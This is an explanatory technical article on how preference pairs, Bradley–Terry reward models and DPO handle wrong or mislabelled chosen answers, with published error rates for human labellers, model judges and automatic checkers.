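# When the preferred answer is wrong: ground-truth labels and model judgements in preference data

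## What does a preference pair record, and what does it leave out?

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one of them marked as better. The marked answer is called the chosen answer and the other the rejected answer, whatever their actual quality. Developers of language models collect many such pairs and train models on them to give answers more like the chosen ones and less like the rejected ones. The chosen answer can be false. The mark can also be put on the worse answer by mistake, which is a different fault but easily confused with the first.

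### From imitation to comparison

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. At that stage it continues a text rather than replying to it. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may continue with more questions about capitals. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate good answers to prompts, and afterwards it replies that the capital is Paris.

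SFT needs someone to supply an answer worth copying. Lambert argues that people and models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Comparison also suits requests that have no answer key. He gives the example of choosing the better of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which can't be looked up the way the name of the US president can. Researchers turned to preferences for requests like this, but developers now also build preference pairs for mathematics, where an answer key exists.

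*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual routine. Developers take a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning, sample two answers to each prompt, have a labeller pick the better one, and train on the picks. The labeller is usually a person, a model or an automatic check.

Labellers often record more than which answer they prefer. In early work at Anthropic, which Lambert describes, they rated each pair on an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Before training a reward model on these ratings, the developers kept only which answer had won and discarded the quality gap, meaning how much better the chosen answer is than the rejected one.

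A model can also choose the preferred answer, either by comparing the two answers or by grading each one. If the model sets the label without checking the answers against anything, the label is a model judgement. Developers can also produce a model judgement without a judge, by sampling many answers to one question from a model and treating the most frequent as correct. This majority-vote label measures only how often the model gives that answer, not whether it is correct.

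Ground-truth labels can come from automatic checks, which compare an answer with a known solution or run it through a test. They can also come from a person who works through the problem or consults a reliable source, but not from one who goes by impression.

Some labels are assigned without inspecting the answers. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) built one dataset by always marking the answer of a stronger model, Gemma-2-9B-IT, as better than the answer of a weaker one, Mistral-7B-Instruct. When a scoring model labelled the same pairs, it picked Gemma's answer only about 70% of the time. Neither method involved checking whether the answers were factually correct.

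### Scores without a zero point

The labels are choices, and training needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a score, written r, and that the chance of a labeller picking answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of three points gives 0.95.

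A reward model is a language model with an extra output that produces one such score for a prompt and an answer. Training adjusts the model to make the labels that people or models gave as probable as possible. For a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss, which training minimizes, is −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)). The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen answer one point below. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

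Adding the same number k to both scores leaves the probability and the loss unchanged, because (r(A) + k) − (r(B) + k) is still r(A) − r(B). Scores of 2 and 1 give σ(1) = 0.73, and so do scores of −3 and −4. If a score above zero meant "acceptable", the first pair would hold two acceptable answers and the second two unacceptable ones, but the comparisons would look identical. More answers to the same prompt don't help, because k shifts all their scores together. k can also differ from prompt to prompt, so scores on different questions can't be meaningfully compared. In a lemma, Rafailov and colleagues state the general result that two reward functions give the same preferences if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt.

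So pairwise data cannot show whether either answer is good enough, even if the labellers are perfectly careful.

Preference data can also record whether any answer is acceptable if labellers are allowed to reject them all. Rho and Lee (2025) add this option in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* and fix its score at 0, so an answer's score measures how far it lies above or below the labeller's threshold for that prompt. In their formula, the chance of each option is proportional to e raised to its score. If two answers score 2 and 1, labellers would reject both about 9% of the time. If the answers score −3 and −4, that rises to about 94%. In either case, 73% of the labellers who do pick an answer pick the first, and an ordinary preference dataset keeps only that 73%.

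Datasets have occasionally come close to recording whether either answer is acceptable. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference offered labellers the option "Neither response is valid", but Rho and Lee point out that NVIDIA used it only to discard samples. Leaving this information out causes problems when a system samples several answers and returns the one with the highest score. In Rho and Lee's experiments, the number of unacceptable answers returned more than doubled as the number of samples rose from 1 to 32.

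The Bradley–Terry formula also assumes that one scale of scores can reproduce all the preferences at once. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, show how restrictive this is. If labellers prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7, the formula implies that they prefer A to C with probability 0.778. Real labellers' preferences need not fit this pattern. When they don't, training still returns the scores that come closest to the observed preferences.

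### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the language model on the pairs directly. Its loss is

L = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ) ]

The symbols are less forbidding than they look:

- x is the prompt, and y⁺ and y⁻ are the chosen and rejected answers as before.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer y after prompt x.
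- π₀(y|x) is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model from which training began.
- β is a positive number that the developer sets. It controls how strongly training holds the model near the reference.
- σ is the logistic function, log is the natural logarithm, and E stands for the average over all pairs in the dataset.

Each ratio compares an answer's current probability with its probability at the start of training. The loss falls when the chosen answer's probability has risen more than the rejected answer's, or fallen less.

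DPO starts from the older method's objective, which is to find a model that earns high scores without straying far from the reference, with β setting the penalty for straying. The exact solution multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e raised to r/β, then divides by a normalising term Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the score gives r = β log(π/π₀) + β log Z(x). The last term is impractical to compute because it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a pair and cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. DPO is possible because adding a constant to both scores changes nothing in that formula, which is also why a preference pair doesn't show whether either answer is acceptable.

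DPO has the same limitation, because its loss depends only on how far training has moved the log-probabilities of the two answers apart. Take β = 0.1, and suppose training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 3. The gap is 5, the number inside σ is 0.5, and the loss is 0.47, down from 0.69 at the start. If training had instead lowered the chosen answer by 2 and the rejected answer by 7, the gap and the loss would be the same, although the chosen answer would have become less likely than it was. Lambert reports that this does occur, with both probabilities falling and the rejected answer's falling further. The gradient, which sets the direction of each training step, raises the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and no term in it depends on whether either answer is true.

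### One sum, four kinds of pair

The possibilities are easy to see when a question has a single right answer. For example, 17 × 24 is 408. Suppose a model gives the answers 408, 410 and 500, and we judge them by correctness.

| Kind of pair | Chosen | Rejected | Is the label reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right over wrong | 408 | 410 | No |
| Right over right | 408, with clear working | 408, with muddled working | Correctness does not rank them |
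| Wrong over wrong | 410 | 500 | Not if 410 counts as less wrong |
| Wrong over right | 410 | 408 | Always |

A reversed label marks the worse answer as better. Of the four kinds of pair, only wrong over right always has a reversed label. In a wrong-over-wrong pair the chosen answer is also false, but the order can still be correct, as when 410, which misses by 2, is chosen over 500, which misses by 92. Counting false chosen answers is therefore a poor way to count labelling mistakes. It overstates them on questions the model mostly gets wrong, because most of those pairs contain no right answer to choose.

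The names "right-over-wrong" and "wrong-over-wrong" come from *Varying Shades of Wrong* (2024), in which Yao, Ding and colleagues set out to train models without any correct answers. They measured how wrong an answer was differently for each task. They scored a proposed shortest path through a network by its length, so if the best route has length 5, a route of length 8 is less wrong than one of length 11. They scored a puzzle with three blanks by the number of blanks filled correctly, and a short biography by the share of its factual claims that retrieved passages supported. They acknowledge that these measures are imperfect.

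Even in the multiplication example, wrongness can be measured by something other than distance from the correct answer. Rounding 17 to 20 and 24 to 25 gives 500. A labeller who sees that step might reasonably prefer "roughly 500" to an unexplained 410, because the first answer shows a usable method and the second looks like a guess. So whether a label that ranks one wrong answer above another is sound or reversed depends on the measure of wrongness, and people who agree on the facts can disagree about the measure. If correctness is the standard, a label that ranks a wrong answer above a right one is reversed whichever measure is used.

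None of this appears in the dataset. All four kinds of pair are stored as a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, and both losses treat them the same way. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when a developer draws chosen answers from one source and rejected answers independently from another, an answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its share among the chosen answers to its share among the rejected ones. If 410 makes up 40% of the chosen answers to our sum and 10% of the rejected ones, while 408 makes up 20% of each, then 410 scores log 4, or about 1.39, and 408 scores 0. A reward model that fits these data perfectly gives 410 an 80% chance of beating 408, because 410 wins 80% of the pairs that compare the two.

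### Better by which standard?

Labellers rarely judge answers on correctness alone. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, but clearer, safer, more helpful or less incorrect than the alternative. Rating scales mix these qualities too. In one example he gives, the top mark is reserved for answers that are correct, clear and notably helpful, while the bottom mark is for answers that are incorrect or unhelpful, so a true but useless answer can get the same mark as a false one.

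Suppose a labeller is told to reward patient explanation. One answer gives only the correct product, 408. The other kindly explains the multiplication but makes a mistake in the last addition and ends at 410. The labeller picks the second. This may be the right choice under the instructions, but the label is reversed if the standard is correctness. If the developer later trains on the pair to improve arithmetic, the fault lies in reusing a label made for a different purpose, and more careful labelling would not have prevented it.

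In other cases, the labeller makes a mistake by their own standards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that a labeller may prefer a longer answer because it seems more helpful, or reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A labeller who was trying to pick the true answer but was swayed by a confident tone has failed at the task as they understood it. Both kinds of case look the same in the data, because the label covers all the differences between the two answers at once. Huang and Goyal note that some of these differences are relevant to the task and others are not, such as writing style in a factual question, and that the chosen answer is sometimes less correct than the rejected one.

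### Two ways of being mistaken

*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines the noise rate, η, as the probability that a pair's observed label is the reverse of its clean label. At η = 0.2, about 200 of every 1,000 pairs have reversed labels. That is at the low end of the 20% to 40% range reported in the studies *ROPO* cites.

A noise rate η means little until the clean label is defined. The label from the labeller who rewarded patient explanation adds to η if clean means correct, but may count as clean if it means helpful. η also differs from disagreement between labellers, which the Bradley–Terry formula already allows for. Under that formula, when two answers are one point apart, 27% of the picks go to the answer with the lower score. Those picks may reflect differences of taste rather than mistakes when the answers are two poems, but they would all be mistakes when the answers are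 408 and 410.

The definition from Liang and colleagues also assumes that every label has the same chance of reversal, whatever the answers contain. A labeller who occasionally clicks the wrong button makes roughly this kind of random error. Systematic error depends on some feature of the answers, such as their length, formatting, confident tone or agreement with the user's stated opinion. Both kinds of error can produce the same η. Suppose two datasets each contain 1,000 arithmetic pairs, with one right and one wrong answer per pair, and 200 reversed labels. In the first, the reversals are scattered at random, so about four in five labels favour the right answer for any type of pair. In the second, the reversed labels are exactly those on pairs where the wrong answer was the more confident one. Every label on such a pair favours the wrong answer, and collecting another 1,000 pairs from the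 same labeller would add more of the same errors.

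## How often is the preferred answer wrong?

Published error rates for preference labels are measured against different standards. Some researchers compare the labels with an answer key, while others compare them with the choices of additional labellers, who can also be wrong.

### People who disagree

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) write that 19% to 37% of crowd workers' preferences are noisy, meaning that they differ from the ground truth, such as a domain expert's choice. Gao and colleagues took the range from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), and their table attributes it to human labels on MT-Bench, a set of questions for testing chatbots.

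The 19% to 37% range most likely measures how often people disagreed with each other, which doesn't show that either person was wrong. Subtracting it from 100 gives agreement of 63% to 81%. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes MT-Bench as a test of how well a model's verdicts match subjective human ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) says Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agrees with human preferences about as often as people do. The table from Gao and colleagues is consistent with that finding, listing 15% to 34% for AI labels on the same benchmark.

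The same table gives noise rates for reward models, such as 26.3% on Stanford Human Preferences and 34.8% on WebGPT. Both datasets record human choices, so these rates are probably also measured against a person's preference.

The rate at which people disagree can be higher or lower than the rate at which they err. If two people each choose between a right and a wrong answer, and each independently picks the wrong one 10% of the time, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. This happens in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of cases, nearly twice the error rate. By the same reasoning, 19% disagreement would mean that each person errs about 11% of the time. But if both are persuaded by the same confident wrong answer, they agree, and their error doesn't show up as disagreement. On matters of taste, they can disagree without either being wrong.

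In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave seven people 21 pairs of answers on which language models had disagreed. Any two people picked the same overall winner only 57.6% of the time, but they agreed 92.8% of the time on which answer had more of a named quality, such as detail. On a pair about choosing a stand mixer, everyone agreed on the three qualities they rated, yet the overall votes split evenly. They saw the same differences between the answers but disagreed about which ones mattered, and an answer key could not settle that disagreement.

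Ground-truth labels can be even less reliable when people grade answers instead of choosing between two. Rao and Callison-Burch compared each human rater's grade with the rounded average of the other raters' grades. The share that matched ranged from 51.4% for essays by language learners to 72.6% for one set of dialogue replies. Nearly half of the average grades for the essays fell exactly halfway between two levels, so the "correct" label depended on whether the researchers rounded up or down.

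Some human labels can be checked against fact. In the PRM800K dataset, people marked individual steps of mathematical solutions as right or wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that about 20% of PRM800K's labels are wrong. This error rate is for single steps, so it doesn't measure how often the same people would choose the wrong one of two complete solutions.

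### Pairs with one right answer

Tan and colleagues argue that crowd workers' labels become less reliable as questions get harder, so the labels in JudgeBench, their benchmark for model judges, come from answer keys and tests. They took difficult exam questions, reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and programming problems, sampled several answers to each from GPT-4o, a strong OpenAI model at the time, and graded every answer automatically. They dropped the questions that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong and built 350 pairs from the rest, each with one correct and one incorrect answer.

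The automatic check sometimes marked a correct answer wrong because of its format. To catch this, Tan and colleagues had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, also grade the answers, and threw out any answer where the two grades differed.

Both answers in a JudgeBench pair come from the same model, so they are similar in style and a judge can't simply pick the better-written one. The pairs are also hard by design, because a model that sometimes gets a question right and sometimes wrong will probably struggle to tell its two answers apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on pairs written by GPT-4o and 44.8% on pairs made from its own answers. Many pairs in ordinary preference data are much easier, so JudgeBench error rates are a poor guide to error rates there.

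Judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position. Tan and colleagues showed judges every pair in both orders. A judge scored a point if it picked the correct answer both times, or picked it once and called a tie the other time. It got no point if it picked a different answer each time.

GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt and 56.6% with a fuller one that told it to write its own answer before comparing. The scoring is stricter than Tan and colleagues suggest when they describe the first result as no better than random guessing. A judge that tossed a coin for each ordering of a pair would pick the correct answer both times in only 25% of pairs, and one that always picked the first answer would score zero. This helps to explain how PandaLM, a judge made from a seven-billion-parameter model, could score 13.1%.

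For the same reason, GPT-4o's 49% of failures may not all have been reversed labels. In some pairs it may have picked the correct answer in one order and the incorrect one in the other. Asking once in a random order would have produced the right label 51% of the time if none of the failures were like that, and about 75% of the time if all of them were.

The test also shows that judging is about as hard as answering. GPT-4o answered 54.6% of the underlying questions correctly and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly. It was better at judging mathematics than at solving it (75.0% against 58.9%), but worse at judging programs than at writing them (59.5% against 73.8%). The best judge that Tan and colleagues tested was o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before replying. At its highest effort setting it scored 80.9%, judging every programming pair correctly but about a third of the knowledge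 pairs incorrectly.

### Judges in 2026

In September 2026, Cao and colleagues published results for 21 judges newer than GPT-4o on 17 datasets, including JudgeBench. Each cell in their full results has two percentages, one for each of two methods, with an arrow between them. The first is the judge's accuracy when it simply picks the better answer. For the second, the judge compares the two answers on 87 qualities, such as clarity, factual accuracy and verbosity, and a formula turns those comparisons into a choice. Cao and colleagues fitted the formula to part of each dataset's labels and tested it on the rest. Only the first percentage measures how often a judge gets the label wrong unaided.

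| Judge | JudgeBench, own choice | JudgeBench, fitted formula | Anthropic's human preferences, own choice | Chatbot Arena's human votes, own choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.5% | 80.5% | 64.2% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 90.9% | 87.0% | 61.6% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 81.2% | 66.2% | 57.9% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.4% | 66.9% | 62.7% | 63.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 50.6% | 66.9% | 53.3% | 55.5% |
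| Mean of all 21 judges | 73.2% | 70.9% | 60.2% | 60.4% |

Kimi-K3, the largest of the 21 models, got 10 of 154 JudgeBench pairs wrong. The formula, a weighted sum of general qualities, made Kimi-K3's judgements less accurate but improved those of the weak DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B. It is probably a poor substitute for working out which answer is correct, but it helps a judge that can't do that.

These scores can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. Cao and colleagues asked for the overall choice with the answers in one order only, so random guessing would score 50%. They also used only 154 test pairs, drawn from a larger collection of 617, which leaves Kimi-K3's score uncertain by about four points either way. Even so, the change in scoring can't explain the whole gain over GPT-4o, whose 56.6% would be at most 78% if each pair were judged in one order. For o3-mini the maximum is 90%,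 so the improvement over the best earlier judge may be small.

If every departure from a dataset's label counted as an error, the two right-hand columns would give Kimi-K3 an error rate of about 6% against checked answers and 36% against human preferences. Some of that 36% must come from people's mistakes and some from differences in taste. A comparison that uses human choices as its only standard can't separate the two.

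An average can also hide a serious fault. Cao and colleagues included pairs from RM-Bench, another benchmark, in which the answer labelled as better is plain and the rejected one is more elaborate and heavily formatted. Mistral-Small-24B picked the answer labelled as better only 29.7% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. With the fitted formula it reached 94.1%, because length and formatting almost determine the labels on those pairs.

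### With the answer key in hand

A judge's job is easier when the developer supplies the correct answer, because the judge only has to check whether a candidate answer matches it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models in this role on four sets of factual questions in *Judging Against the Reference*. GPT-5 graded between 97.6% and 100% of the candidate answers correctly, depending on the question set.

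They then replaced the correct reference with a false one and told the judges to grade by it. For a question about the best goalkeeper, they might replace Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. A judge that follows its instructions should then accept the answer that names Joyce John II and fail the one that names Buffon. On a set of science questions, these swaps cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%, and that of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, from 96.0% to 36.2%. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Reasoning at length seems to help. Qwen-3-30B fell to 49.3%, but the version that reasons first scored 85.2%.

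The judges' own knowledge explains most of this. When Lee and colleagues swapped in the answer a judge would have given, the judge's accuracy hardly changed. Swapping in a very famous person lowered accuracy more than swapping in an obscure one.

"Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with the reference, so a judge that did not accept Joyce John II was marked wrong even though it was right about football. A judge's tendency to favour what it learned in training over the reference is harmful when the reference is better, for instance because a record has been broken since the training ended. The judge may then mark the outdated answer as correct and the current one as wrong, which reverses the label. If the reference itself contains a mistake, the same tendency could keep the label correct. A label that a model sets with an answer key is therefore much safer than one it sets alone,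 but it still depends partly on what the model learned in training.

### Different judges, the same mistakes

A developer who distrusts a single judge can take the majority vote of three. If each judge mislabels 10% of pairs and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 2.8% of pairs. If all three mislabel the same pairs, the majority is still wrong on 10%.

The evidence is closer to the second case. Rao and Callison-Burch compared ordinary language-model judges with two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities for a fixed list of answers without writing any reasoning. One might expect such different designs to fail on different items. All the judges graded essays, chat replies and other texts against written criteria, rather than choosing between two answers.

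Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of graded texts, 84 errors in all. Three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek graded the same items, and 96.0% of their verdicts repeated Jev's wrong grade. If the errors had been independent, about 50.3% would have. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Each company's more expensive model did little better, and 94.8% of those models' verdicts repeated Jev's errors.

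A grade counts as wrong here if it differs from the human label, which is usually a rounded average of several ratings. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on texts with several raters, 62 were on items the raters disagreed on. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that the average doesn't reflect. Disagreement can't explain the shared errors on items where the raters were unanimous, but there were few of those.

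Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges together provided about as much information as two independent votes. When Rao and Callison-Burch pooled their own judges' verdicts, the result was never clearly more accurate than the best single judge. Agreement among many judges is therefore weak evidence that a label is right, especially if all the judges are language models.

### When the checker is wrong

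Ground-truth labels also have errors, because somebody has to write the answer key and the program that compares answers with it. In their October 2026 review, Gupta and Joshi collect measured error rates for both.

Rule-based checkers for mathematics look only at the final answer. In the studies reviewed, at least 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but they also rejected 7% to 14% of right answers in mathematics on average, and 42% to 65% on general-science questions. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. These most often differed from the answer key in language, formatting or notation, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2.

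A checker's settings greatly affect which answers it accepts. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the key. One checker also accepted answers that were off by one when the correct number was 10,000 or more.

Checkers for code more often pass wrong answers, because tests can miss a program's faults. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 80 times as many tests, models' pass rates fell by up to 19.3% to 28.9%. But more tests don't guarantee better labels. On a similar set called MBPP, only about half of the programs that passed the original tests and failed the extended ones were wrong.

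Larger programming tasks leave more room for error. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to repair faults in real software. A program that repeatedly searched for weaknesses in the tests found a known-wrong repair that passed them on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Ordinary wrong repairs should pass less often, because they aren't chosen to exploit those weaknesses. In one study of tests written by language models, by contrast, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the correct repair.

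The answer key may also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi report wrong reference solutions for 11% of HumanEval problems, and annotation errors in 62% of a sample of tasks that involve turning questions into database queries.

Some developers use a language model as the checker because it can recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Language models used as checkers have sometimes approved an answer consisting of a single colon.

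These rates are for single answers, and the rates for pairs can be very different. Suppose a developer samples two answers, checks both, and keeps the pair if exactly one passes. When one answer is right and the other is wrong, the checker reverses the label only if it rejects the right answer and accepts the wrong one. If these mistakes are independent, the language-model checker makes both in 0.162 × 0.336, or about 5%, of such pairs.

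The more generous checker does more harm when both answers are wrong. It accepts exactly one of them 45% of the time, and the developer then records a false answer as correct. If the model writing the answers is right on 20% of its attempts, about 62% of the chosen answers in the finished dataset are false, although fewer than 4% of the labels rank a wrong answer above a right one. With the rule-based checker's rates, no chosen answer is false, and the rejected answer is also right in about 2.5% of the pairs. On hard questions, a checker that is somewhat too generous therefore spoils far more pairs than one that is somewhat too strict.

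The calculation oversimplifies by assuming that the checker errs equally often on every question. One model-based checker in the review rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

### Top scores for poor answers

Scores in a dataset can also be plainly wrong. Argilla, a company that makes tools for reviewing training data, reported that some very poor answers in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset labelled by a model, had top scores.

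A small share of faulty scores can reverse a larger share of pairs. Suppose four answers to a prompt deserve scores of 8, 7, 5 and 1, but the dataset gives the last one a 10. Three of the six possible pairs include that answer, and all three are reversed. If the developer makes only one pair per prompt and always prefers the top-scored answer, that pair is reversed whichever answer is rejected. If 1 in 100 answers had a false top score, about 4 in 100 prompts would include one, so the error rate among the pairs would be roughly four times the error rate among the scores.

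Anyone who read a sample of the top-scored answers would quickly notice the fault, but filtering the dataset down to those answers would keep every faulty one.

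## What does training do with a pair whose preferred answer is wrong?

Training treats a false chosen answer exactly as it treats a true one. However, the effect on accuracy varies widely, because raising the probability of one wrong answer and lowering that of another also changes the probability of answers outside the pair, including the correct one.

### What one training step does

The DPO loss for one pair is −log σ(u), where σ is the logistic function and u is β times the increase in the chosen answer's log-probability lead over the rejected answer, relative to the reference model. Deriving the gradient takes three steps.

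1. The slope of −log σ(u) with respect to u is −(1 − σ(u)), which equals −σ(−u).
2. The reference model is frozen, so its probabilities are constants and vanish when u is differentiated. That leaves β[∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)], where ∇ marks the direction in parameter space that raises a quantity fastest.
3. Multiplying the two gives ∇L = −β σ(−u) [∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)].

Each training step moves the parameters against the gradient, which raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−u) scales the gradient. It starts at 0.5 for every pair and shrinks as training widens the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities. With β = 0.1, it is 0.38 once the gap has widened by 5 and 0.05 once it has widened by 30. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving this factor out can make the language model degenerate.

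A reversed label swaps y⁺ and y⁻. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the label is correct, so the model takes a step of the same size in the wrong direction. If the other pairs in the dataset have moved the model the opposite way, u is negative and the weight rises above 0.5, to 0.88 at a gap of −20. DPO therefore gives the most weight to pairs that conflict with the rest of the data, and when most labels are correct, many of those pairs will be the reversed ones.

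### Three answers and no shared parameters

Suppose a model can give only three answers to a question. A is correct and has probability 0.2, B is wrong and has probability 0.3, and C is more wrong than B and has probability 0.5. A labeller compares B with C and marks B as better. This is a wrong-over-wrong pair with a correct label.

The model gives each answer a number called a logit, raises e to that number, and divides by the total so that the probabilities sum to one. Let each logit be a separate parameter. The total cancels in log π(B) − log π(C), which leaves B's logit minus C's. A training step therefore raises B's logit, lowers C's by the same amount, and leaves A's alone. After a total change of δ in each direction, A's probability is

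P(A) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3e^δ + 0.5e^−δ)

| δ | A (correct) | B (less wrong, chosen) | C (more wrong, rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| 0.26 | 0.205 | 0.399 | 0.396 |
| 0.51 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.680 | 0.153 |
| 2 | 0.080 | 0.892 | 0.027 |

The correct answer rises a little at first because C loses more than B gains. It returns to its starting value at δ = 0.51 and only falls after that.

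The general rule takes a few lines. Call the starting probabilities a, b and c. A is above its start as long as the denominator is below 1, which means a + be^δ + ce^−δ < a + b + c. Rearranging gives b(e^δ − 1) < c(1 − e^−δ). The right-hand side equals ce^−δ(e^δ − 1), so dividing both sides by e^δ − 1 leaves b < ce^−δ, or

c/b > e^δ

A ends up more likely than it started only if the starting ratio of C to B exceeds e^δ. Here that ratio is 5/3, so δ must be below about 0.51. If B had started out more likely than C, A would have become less likely from the first step.

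The correct answer, A, has far more room to gain probability when the rejected answer, C, is common and the chosen one, B, is rare. If A, B and C start at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, the ratio of C to B is 7. A rises to 0.27 at δ = 1 and stays above 0.2 until δ = 1.95. But B is at 0.37 by δ = 1, so a developer who takes the model's most likely answer still gets a wrong one.

The loss does not make training stop where A peaks. In the first example, with β = 0.1, the weight at that point is still 0.49. If every label favours B, the loss keeps falling as δ grows, and A approaches zero unless the developer stops training.

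When labellers disagree, training does have a stopping point. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) shows that if a share α of labellers prefers B to C, perfect training multiplies the starting odds of B over C by (α/(1 − α)) raised to the power 1/β. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the odds grow 58-fold and the correct answer, A, ends with a probability of 0.08. With β = 1, the odds grow by half and A ends at 0.205. The same mild preference between two wrong answers can therefore raise the probability of the correct one or greatly reduce it, depending on β, which is chosen independently of the labels.

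### What shared parameters change

A real network uses the same parameters to produce every answer to every prompt, so a training step on one pair also changes the probabilities of answers outside that pair. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) traces these side effects through training. Each rejected answer has a weak effect, but the effects are substantial when added up over a whole dataset.

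This can make the correct answer, A, more likely even where the table shows it falling. Suppose B breaks 17 × 24 into parts but makes a mistake in the last addition, while C is a guess with no working. Making B more likely also makes the model more likely to break a product into parts, a method that gives 408 when the model makes no mistake and that works for other products too. The same mechanism can do harm. If the labeller picked B for its confident tone, training makes the model sound more confident on this question and on others.

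Rejected answers also affect the model's habits. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, the words or parts of words that the model produces one at a time. *GAW-PO* (2026) points out that DPO gives every token of a rejected answer the same weight, whether or not that token was the reason for the rejection. If C was sound until its last line, training also pushes down the probability of the sound lines. However, *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025), which measured the upward and downward pushes separately, suggests that the downward push may be part of why DPO generalises better than SFT.

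Training can also lower the probability of an option that no label concerned, even without shared habits. In the three-answer example, the two pushes cancelled for A because both acted on the same set of options. In longer answers they often don't cancel. Once the chosen and rejected answers have diverged, each continues from its own preceding text, so the push down acts alone on the options at that point in the rejected answer. It lowers one option's logit and raises the others' logits in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most probable option gains most. For example, if three options have probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, pushing down the last one with a step of size 1 changes them to 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The middle option loses over a quarter of its probability, although no label concerned it.

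This is the squeezing effect, which *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes as lowering the probability of every response except the most probable one. It is strongest when the rejected answer was already unlikely. The shrinking weight should protect against this, but *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle images and text, found that it often doesn't shrink enough. So a wrong rejected answer tends to make the model's most probable answer even more probable, which helps if that answer is correct but entrenches the mistake if it isn't.

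### When the chosen answer falls too

Both answers in a pair can become less likely while the DPO loss improves. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the drop in the preferred answer's likelihood "likelihood displacement". They consider it benign if the answers that become more likely are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

They produced it with one-word answers to a single prompt, in which the model had to say whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the probability of variants such as "yes" rose instead, which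 does no harm.

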